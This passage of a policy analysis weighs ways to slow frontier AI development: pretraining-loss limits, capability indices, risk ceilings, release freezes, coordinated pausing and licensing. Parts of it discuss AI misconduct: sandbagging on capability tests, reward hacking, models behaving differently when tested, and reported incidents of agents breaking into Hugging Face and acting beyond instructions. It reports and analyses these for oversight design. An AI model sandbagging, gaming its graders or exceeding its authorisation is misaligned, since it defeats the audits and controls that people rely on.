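The range is not a proposed first limit, however. Pachocki wants an industry standard to specify both that limit and the milestone that goes with it, and developers have agreed on neither. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees told critics the company was not making a specific proposal. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki also did not say who would judge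 compliance.

Choosing the first limit would take a lot of guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Setting the milestone would be no easier. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, wrote that we do not know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and are unlikely to find out soon. If so, developers would have to either stay below the first limit indefinitely or accept weaker evidence.

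### How fast loss is falling

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

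OpenAI would need about five to six months to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range at the newer rate, or roughly three years at the older one. If the newer rate holds, developers have very little time to agree on a limit before somebody passes it.

But it might not hold. The second line covers only nine months and a few models, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the drop may be a one-off. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company fixed its pretraining problems, then applied all the methods it had accumulated, with plenty of spare compute to do so. gw does not claim to be sure of this, but thinks METR should have listed it as a possible explanation.

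Some of the drop could also come from how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. The held-out set is small and consists of code, which recent models have seen more of in training. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* make the use of code somewhat less worrying. He measured open-weight models on code, web text and other data, and the three sets of losses correlated strongly.

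Even if the acceleration is real, it does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the slow part of the graph covers a period of rapid progress.

### Progress that loss does not register

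On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in a post that also discussed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. It also gives figures for OpenAI's models:

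| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below 0.90, OpenAI could still have built o3, but not GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower on this index.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. The third is that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems. For example, a model rewarded for high scores can learn to exploit mistakes in the grading.

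Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss limit would not prevent. He used the loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

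If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so they might slow down less. But reinforcement learning may run out of easy gains without a better pretrained model to start from. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter AI without breaking the limit.

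### Tokenizers and deliberate mistakes

A model's loss depends partly on how its company divides text into tokens. Suppose that two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and that the negative logarithms add up to 104 for each. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 130 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. If another company's splits it into 160, its model has a loss of 0.65, which would already be below a minimum allowed loss of 0.70. Davidmanheim thinks this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

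This is fairly easy to fix. Ivanov normalised his losses so that they did not depend on the tokenizer, and a regulator could do the same by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Companies would also have to use the same test text. At the moment each uses its own code, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues expect a reasonable third party could produce a shared dataset without much trouble.

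Cheating is harder to deal with. Companies usually want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. It is easy to make a model predict badly without making it much less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite if one appears in the test, but it could still be extremely capable.

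A company could do the same thing less obviously, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model predicts nine tokens out of ten correctly, giving each 99%, but gives the correct tenth token only 0.01%. Its loss is 0.93. Another model gets eight right at 60% each and gives the correct token 20% in the other two cases. It is less accurate, but its loss is only 0.73. A company could therefore keep a capable model's loss above the limit by training it to be overconfident when it is wrong.

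Auditors could look for this by reading the training code and data. They could also train the model a little further to see whether its loss drops suddenly, which would suggest that the company had hidden some of the model's ability. Some cases would be unclear even to honest auditors. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and this could also raise the loss. Stein-Perlman thinks loss is very easy to game. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

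### Methods that nobody may use yet

A loss limit applies only to the models a company trains, so its researchers can keep looking for better pretraining methods. Those methods would add to the overhang, and a foreign developer that stole them could use them immediately. If gw's explanation is right, the drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may show what happens when a company uses such a backlog.

Larsen and colleagues answer that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. Limits on research compute, for instance, leave companies with chips they could quickly move back to research. A loss limit also lets reinforcement learning continue, which slightly reduces the capability overhang. A temporary delay does harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and developers could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would still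 much prefer a version of the loss limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

Without such a restriction, delaying a training run may achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The project thinks this figure is slightly too low. If a company instead waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks.

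Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit is a good proposal, but not as good as others. In the simple version they evaluated, companies would not train any model to a loss below the limit for at least the next few months. This would slow progress somewhat and give the industry a first common standard, which could later cover more than pretraining. They support it only if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They are not very worried about where to set the limit, because they think AI development should slow down now in any case.

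### Capability indices

Instead of loss, Kaplan suggests combining several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, but harder to measure. Even with extensive access to Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI speeds up research there.

For overall capability, researchers combine many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to do this for a set of mathematics questions. The probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

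1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the models' results, and Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. Models that have taken different tests can then appear on one scale.

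An index is a better basis for a limit than loss because it reflects improvements from reinforcement learning. However, it only covers what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI found an acceleration in measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but found none on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A ceiling on the index could therefore block a model that was merely excellent at mathematics and allow one with a dangerous ability that no benchmark covered.

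Benchmarks also stop being informative when models become too good at them. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is 4 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 98% of the time. Another 2 units of ability adds less than two percentage points. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Small errors matter because progress is fast. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year on the ECI, so a two-point error equals about six weeks of progress.

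A ceiling would also give companies a reason to make their models do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect it by fine-tuning the model on the tasks in question. A model that was hiding an ability should improve much faster than one that never had it. AI systems could also search the company's research records for signs that staff had trained a model to underperform. But a model might sandbag without instruction from the company, and then those records might contain nothing suspicious.

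The project would use an index mainly to adjust other limits, such as the share of compute that a company must devote to customers. A mistake in the index would then make those limits somewhat too strict or too loose, but it would not determine whether a company may train a model at all. The project also suggests including some private benchmarks in the index so that companies cannot prepare for them.

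### A ceiling on risk

People who want to slow AI down mostly care about capability because it creates danger. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested limiting the danger directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as company employees. They would estimate the probability that each company's work over some future period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The weighted average of their estimates for each company would have to stay below a maximum.

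The project's example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. It assumes that this period would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With a ceiling on risk, the United States might reduce that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China. For three leading companies, the project says, the 40% works out to roughly 1% per company per month.

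A simplified calculation gives about the same result. If each company adds the same independent risk *p* every month, then *n* companies have a total risk over *m* months of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nm*).

With a ceiling of 1% risk per company per month, three companies over 18 months (54 company-months) would have a total risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The full-speed figure of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would require companies to cut their monthly risk by more than half.

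The formula also shows that a fixed monthly ceiling allows more total risk the longer the period lasts. If the slowdown stretched the same period to three years and companies stayed at 1%, the total would rise to 66%. Keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling just under 0.5%. Doubling the number of companies would have the same effect as doubling the time. In reality, the risk would vary from month to month. The project expects the early months to be safer, so the highest monthly limit would be above 1%.

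A risk of 1% a month is extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times as much risk per hour. The AI Futures Project calls its own figure enormously high, but thinks keeping risk even that low could be extremely difficult when AI is changing so quickly.

In return, the ceiling would let companies choose the cheapest way to become safer. A company could switch to a method that used ten times as much compute but left the model's reasoning readable, or withdraw a model it caught trying to sabotage research. Neither a compute cap nor a loss limit would reward either step. Unlike a fixed percentage of research compute, the ceiling would also slow companies most when the danger was greatest.

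All of this depends on the assessors' judgment, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a probability. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 1% and 3%. Their equally weighted average is 1.4%, which is over the limit. If the government replaced the most pessimistic assessor with one who agreed with the most optimistic, the average would fall to about 0.5%, though the company had not changed. Companies would therefore put pressure on the assessors and on whoever chose them. A hostile government could use the same discretion to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute cap that applies equally to everyone.

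Outsiders would have trouble noticing if this happened. For example, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. With evidence that ambiguous, an assessor could change an estimate a good deal and no one could show it was wrong.

In August, the AI Futures Project said a limit on risk was probably the ideal form of regulation, if a government had time to prepare and carried it out well. By December, Lifland and his colleagues preferred to cap research compute. They thought disputes over which models to block were unavoidable with the current science of risk assessment.

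## What would a freeze on releasing new models achieve if training continued?

A release freeze bars AI companies from offering new models to outsiders but lets them keep training models and using them internally. Nobody has to measure capability or estimate risk to enforce it. Under a training moratorium, companies stop training but may keep selling their current models and release any they have already trained. A government could also impose both rules.

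### The four combinations

With neither rule in force, every harm in the table grows as models improve. The other three combinations reduce different harms:

| Harm | Training continues, no releases | No training, releases continue | No training, no releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Limited to what today's public models can do | Grows until companies have released their waiting models | Limited to what today's public models can do |
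| Job disruption | Slower, though employers keep adopting today's models | Continues while waiting models come out, then slows | Slower, though employers keep adopting today's models |
| Theft of model weights (parameters) | Grows, because there are better models to steal | Limited to models that already exist | Limited to models that already exist |
| Loss of control inside a company | Grows | Limited mainly to existing models | Limited mainly to existing models |
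| AI R&D automation | Continues with ever better models | Continues with existing models | Continues with existing models |

A release freeze would prevent some copying by foreign developers. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. A release freeze would stop them from distilling a new model, since that requires training on its answers, but they could still steal its weights.

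### Research behind a release freeze

The main weakness of a release freeze is that a company can still use its best model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In April, the company gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic explained in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that it did this because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. The company released nothing comparable to the public until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, fifteen weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for research use would tend to do the reverse, giving the public a model before the company could use it for research.

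A model can also do harm before anyone releases it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

Regulators and the public would know less about new models under a freeze. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had published system cards only for models that it made generally available. Outsiders can also test a public model themselves. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. During a freeze, outsiders would depend on what companies chose to tell them, unless the law also required reports on internal models.

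The gap between internal and public models would widen for as long as the freeze lasted. At the recent rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a one-year freeze would widen it by most of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When the freeze ended, employers and hackers would get a year's progress at once. Delaying every model by 30 days would have a much smaller effect, because the public would stay 30 days behind and releases would soon resume at their usual pace.

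A freeze could free compute for research. If customer use fell by half at the company in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, and the company moved the freed chips to capabilities research, that research would get about 15% more compute.

Over a longer period, a freeze with no clear end should discourage investment in training, because developers would lose revenue. There is little evidence of how large this effect would be. In June 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the next model, GPT-5.6, would go to a few partners first, and that the company might postpone its stock market listing to 2027. Shares in SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI, fell on the news, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). This is weak evidence about a long freeze, because the two announcements came together and the delay to the model was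 short.

The other argument for a release freeze is that violations are easy to detect. Customers and competitors would notice a forbidden public launch within hours, whereas inspectors might need months to find a secret training run. A government could therefore start a release freeze almost immediately and use the time to prepare limits on training.

### What a training moratorium leaves out

A moratorium that covered only training would stop companies from building better models in secret, but they could still get more out of existing ones by giving a model better software tools, letting it reason for longer or having several copies work together. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a "max" setting that gives the model more time to reason and an "ultra" mode in which it hands parts of a job to other agents. On ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, all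 three GPT-5.6 models improved strongly with more reasoning.

Companies could also release models they had finished before the moratorium began. If the moratorium had started in March 2026, Anthropic would already have had an early version of Mythos Preview and could legally have sold it to anyone. A government worried about misuse would need to freeze releases as well.

### Models that companies have withheld or delayed

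A freeze on public access can cover a service that people already use. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it added privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The order concerned privacy, and OpenAI kept developing new models.

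Companies have occasionally withheld models voluntarily. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz describes Mythos Preview as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to be withheld entirely from the public at first. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

In June 2026, the US government intervened twice because of what models could do. Anthropic had released the same model under two names: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June, an export control order barred all foreign nationals from using either, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the reported bypass of the safeguards had revealed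 only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

OpenAI was still free to launch GPT-5.6 in June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to selected partners on the 26th. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the government had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

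A freeze on open weights has to come before publication, because a company cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in summer 2025 before publishing it that August. Altman said the company needed the second delay for more safety checks, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.

Companies can also block particular uses of a model and leave it available for the rest. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter that sent some cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. Users complained that the filter also blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. This approach reduces misuse with less disruption than a complete freeze, but it depends on the filter separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

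Only a freeze on internal use affects the company's own research. In July 2026, OpenAI cut off staff access to a model that could work for long periods, after the model took actions that users had not authorised. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's earlier tests had missed this behaviour and that it was discovered through limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI added new evaluations before restoring limited access. A total ban on internal use would have prevented the unauthorised actions, but the company might not have learned about the problem.

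### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed linking training and release to the same tests. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities.
2. If a model shows such a capability, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
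3. Other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates the result and adds safeguards. The others strengthen their safeguards where necessary.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety standard, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett's proposal would also stop the training that produced the danger, which a release freeze would not. But they leave open the most contentious details, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar to the one that has it. A narrow definition of "similar" would let competitors keep training, while a broad one could stop most of the industry because of one bad result.

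The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, because one organisation would test every company's models and decide when work could resume. A contract might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and a company could choose to pay the penalty for breaking the contract and keep training. If companies used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

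OpenAI has since carried out parts of this plan alone. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" dangerous capabilities, and during development as well for models with "Critical" ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

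Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company had resumed some work and smaller runs were continuing, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Astra and the Hugging Face break-in had prompted the slowdown.

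Anthropic did not join the pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations, and limited access to its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

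On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after disclosing earlier that day that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An incident prompted this pause, whereas Alaga and Schuett wanted tests to detect the danger before an incident occurred. Pachocki's "common limits" would also bind several developers at once, but they have not agreed on any. Amodei's warning about coordination without government support suggests that the legal obstacle remains too.

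### Who can order a freeze, and how companies could avoid it

A company can freeze its own releases at any time. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets the US government vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but describes companies' participation as voluntary (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Export controls are binding and can apply to foreign employees and to software with a built-in model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the June order did not bar Americans, so a company able to verify nationality could have kept selling to them. A freeze for everyone would have a firmer legal basis if Congress passed a law, which could also make government approval a permanent requirement.

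The law would have to define "new model", since a company could put new weights behind an old name and call the change an update. Product names are already a poor guide. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, while OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting names for tiers it can upgrade separately. Banning any change to a model's weights would close this loophole, but it would also block safety fixes. A regulator could allow those fixes and regularly test public models for unexplained jumps in capability.

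Companies could also release a model abroad. They already treat countries differently. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examines 375 releases between 2018 and May 2026, notes that developers have sometimes launched models late in the EU and UK or not at all. A freeze in one country would protect its residents from job disruption, but not from a hacker using the model elsewhere. To prevent this, the developer's home country would have to forbid it from releasing the model anywhere.

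Developers could use exceptions for partners to get around the freeze. The GPT-5.6 preview began with 20 partners, according to The Stack. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI shared the names with the government, which gave feedback, and planned to expand the list the following week. If partners could build the model into their own products, 20 of them might give millions of people access. A freeze would therefore have to limit what partners may do with a model as well as how many there are.

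Even without partners, a company could use the model internally and sell the software, designs or research the model produces. Customers might then buy that work instead of paying people to do it.

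## When does licensing become a slowdown?

A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority approves it, so it works like a freeze that ends separately for each model. It barely slows AI development if the authority decides quickly and approves nearly everything, but it can slow development as much as a pause if the authority decides slowly or sets a standard that no developer can meet.

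### Registration, reporting, audit and permission

Unlike weaker duties such as registration, reporting and auditing, a licence requirement stops a project until the developer gets permission. Registration means telling the government that a model exists or that a training run is about to start. Reporting adds information such as test results and accidents, and an audit sends an outsider to check that information. A developer can do all of this and continue the project whatever the outsider finds. Some laws also let a government halt a project it considers dangerous, but the project continues until the government acts.

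In May 2026, METR audited what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR could publish this criticism, but Anthropic did not need its approval to continue.

### How a licence would work

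A licensing law first has to specify who needs a licence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, suggests applying its own proposed rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

A licensing law must specify whether a company needs approval before training a model, before its own staff use it, or before releasing it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Like a release freeze, that power would not restrict internal use.

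Next, the applicant submits evidence. For a release licence, this could be test results or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. An applicant for a training licence has no model to test yet, so it can offer only forecasts, security plans and results from earlier models.

The decision could fall to an existing agency, to a new department like the one proposed in a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, or partly to private evaluators. Amodei would accept testing by private evaluators if the government authorised and inspected them.

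Finally, the law needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the authority misses it. Under American drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An overworked AI regulator would let dangerous models through under the first rule and hold up harmless ones under the second.

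### What a review adds to the schedule

Suppose a company takes *g* months to develop each generation of its models, and each review takes *d* months. If the company may train the next model during the review, it releases its *n*th model after *ng* + *d* months, a delay of *d* months however many generations have passed. If it has to wait for each review to end before training the next model, it releases its *n*th model after *n*(*g* + *d*) months, a delay of *nd* months.

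With four months per generation, the sixth model would arrive after 24 months without any review. Reviews would change this as follows:

| Length of review | Sixth model if training continues during review | Sixth model if the company must wait | Speed of progress if the company must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 25 | Month 30 | 80% of normal |
| 3 months | Month 27 | Month 42 | 57% |
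| 6 months | Month 30 | Month 60 | 40% |

The first column is for a regulator that can review several models at once. If it can review only one at a time, at six months each, models arrive faster than it can review them, and the sixth is licensed in month 40 instead of month 30.

The other columns assume that waiting stops all progress towards the next model, an assumption that is probably too strong. If researchers keep running experiments during the review, they will start the next generation with better methods and finish it sooner. Because of this effect, the AI Futures Project estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A licence that covers training but not research could therefore delay every model and still gain little time. A licence for internal use would gain more, because the company's researchers could not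 use the new model until the review ended.

A review of fixed length also slows progress more as AI development speeds up. If AI-led research cut the time per generation from four months to two, a three-month review of each generation would hold progress to 40% of its speed without review, instead of 57%.

### When nobody can qualify

A licence becomes a prohibition if no applicant can meet its standard. This can happen by accident if regulators require proof that a model is safe, which sounds reasonable but which nobody knows how to provide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. No one can anticipate every dangerous ability, and small changes to a test's wording can change the result.

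Running more tests would solve only part of the problem. To show with 95% confidence that something fails less often than once in *N* attempts, a tester needs about 3*N* attempts without a failure. Three million clean trials would support a claim that a model sabotages fewer than one task in a million. A developer could run that many, but the results would prove little if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the danger arises in a situation nobody tested.

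Whether the licence amounts to a ban therefore depends largely on the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two approaches. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify stepping in, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety". When the evidence is unclear, the first approach allows the model and the second blocks it.

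Even the stricter rule would allow many models today. As Righetti points out, a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability probably does not pose that danger, so its developer can argue that it is too weak to do much harm. That argument stops working as models improve. If the standard never changed, a regulator could therefore approve every application for years and then refuse all of them, and the rule would work much like a ceiling on capability.

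### Drugs and nuclear reactors

New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or the European Union, according to Amodei. Most of that time goes into the clinical trials that an application requires. The FDA aims to review a finished application in about a year, or eight months for a priority drug.

Most unsuccessful drugs are also dropped before their developers apply to sell them. The trade group BIO calculated that between 2011 and 2020, about 91% of American applications to sell a drug succeeded, but only 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials were eventually approved. An AI regulator could likewise publish a short review time and a high approval rate while its evidence requirements delayed or ended most projects.

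A reactor licence comes before construction, so it is closer to a licence for training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took nearly four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied for combined construction and operating licences for 28 reactors. The NRC licensed 14, and the applicants withdrew or suspended the rest, mostly for economic reasons. Companies built only the two at Vogtle. Politicians can shorten the wait. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

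Reactor regulators can set a demanding standard without banning reactors because engineers know how to estimate the risk. Scholefield and colleagues cite the NRC's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. No single reactor could run long enough to demonstrate that, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable method for estimating how likely a model is to escape control.

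Delays also matter more for AI than for drugs, because an approved drug stays useful for decades, while a frontier model that spent a year in review would be several generations old when it came out. An AI model can also help its developer build the next one before it is approved, which a drug can't do. And a drug trial mainly endangers its participants, whereas an AI model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

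### The laws in force

None of the main American or European laws on frontier models requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing one:

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it after release |
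| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government vetting for up to 30 days before release | None |

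The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Act is stricter than the two state laws, which rely on publicity and fines, because the Commission can remove a model from the market. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan disclosed, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

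The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

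Two proposals in Congress would go further, but both would also override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require audits of the leading developers every six months but would not let the government block a model. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

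Until Congress acts, the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order cannot repeal them. Anthropic opposes federal pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, which includes fines that rise with repeated violations and a power to block or deter dangerous deployments.

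### What the president could do without Congress

LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the US government could not license frontier AI under existing laws, though they provide some of the powers a licensing system would need. Most of these are in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Biden administration used the Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. In theory, a president could also use it to allocate chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. LawAI considers this unlikely because it would be a more aggressive use than any before of a power that no president has used since the Cold War.

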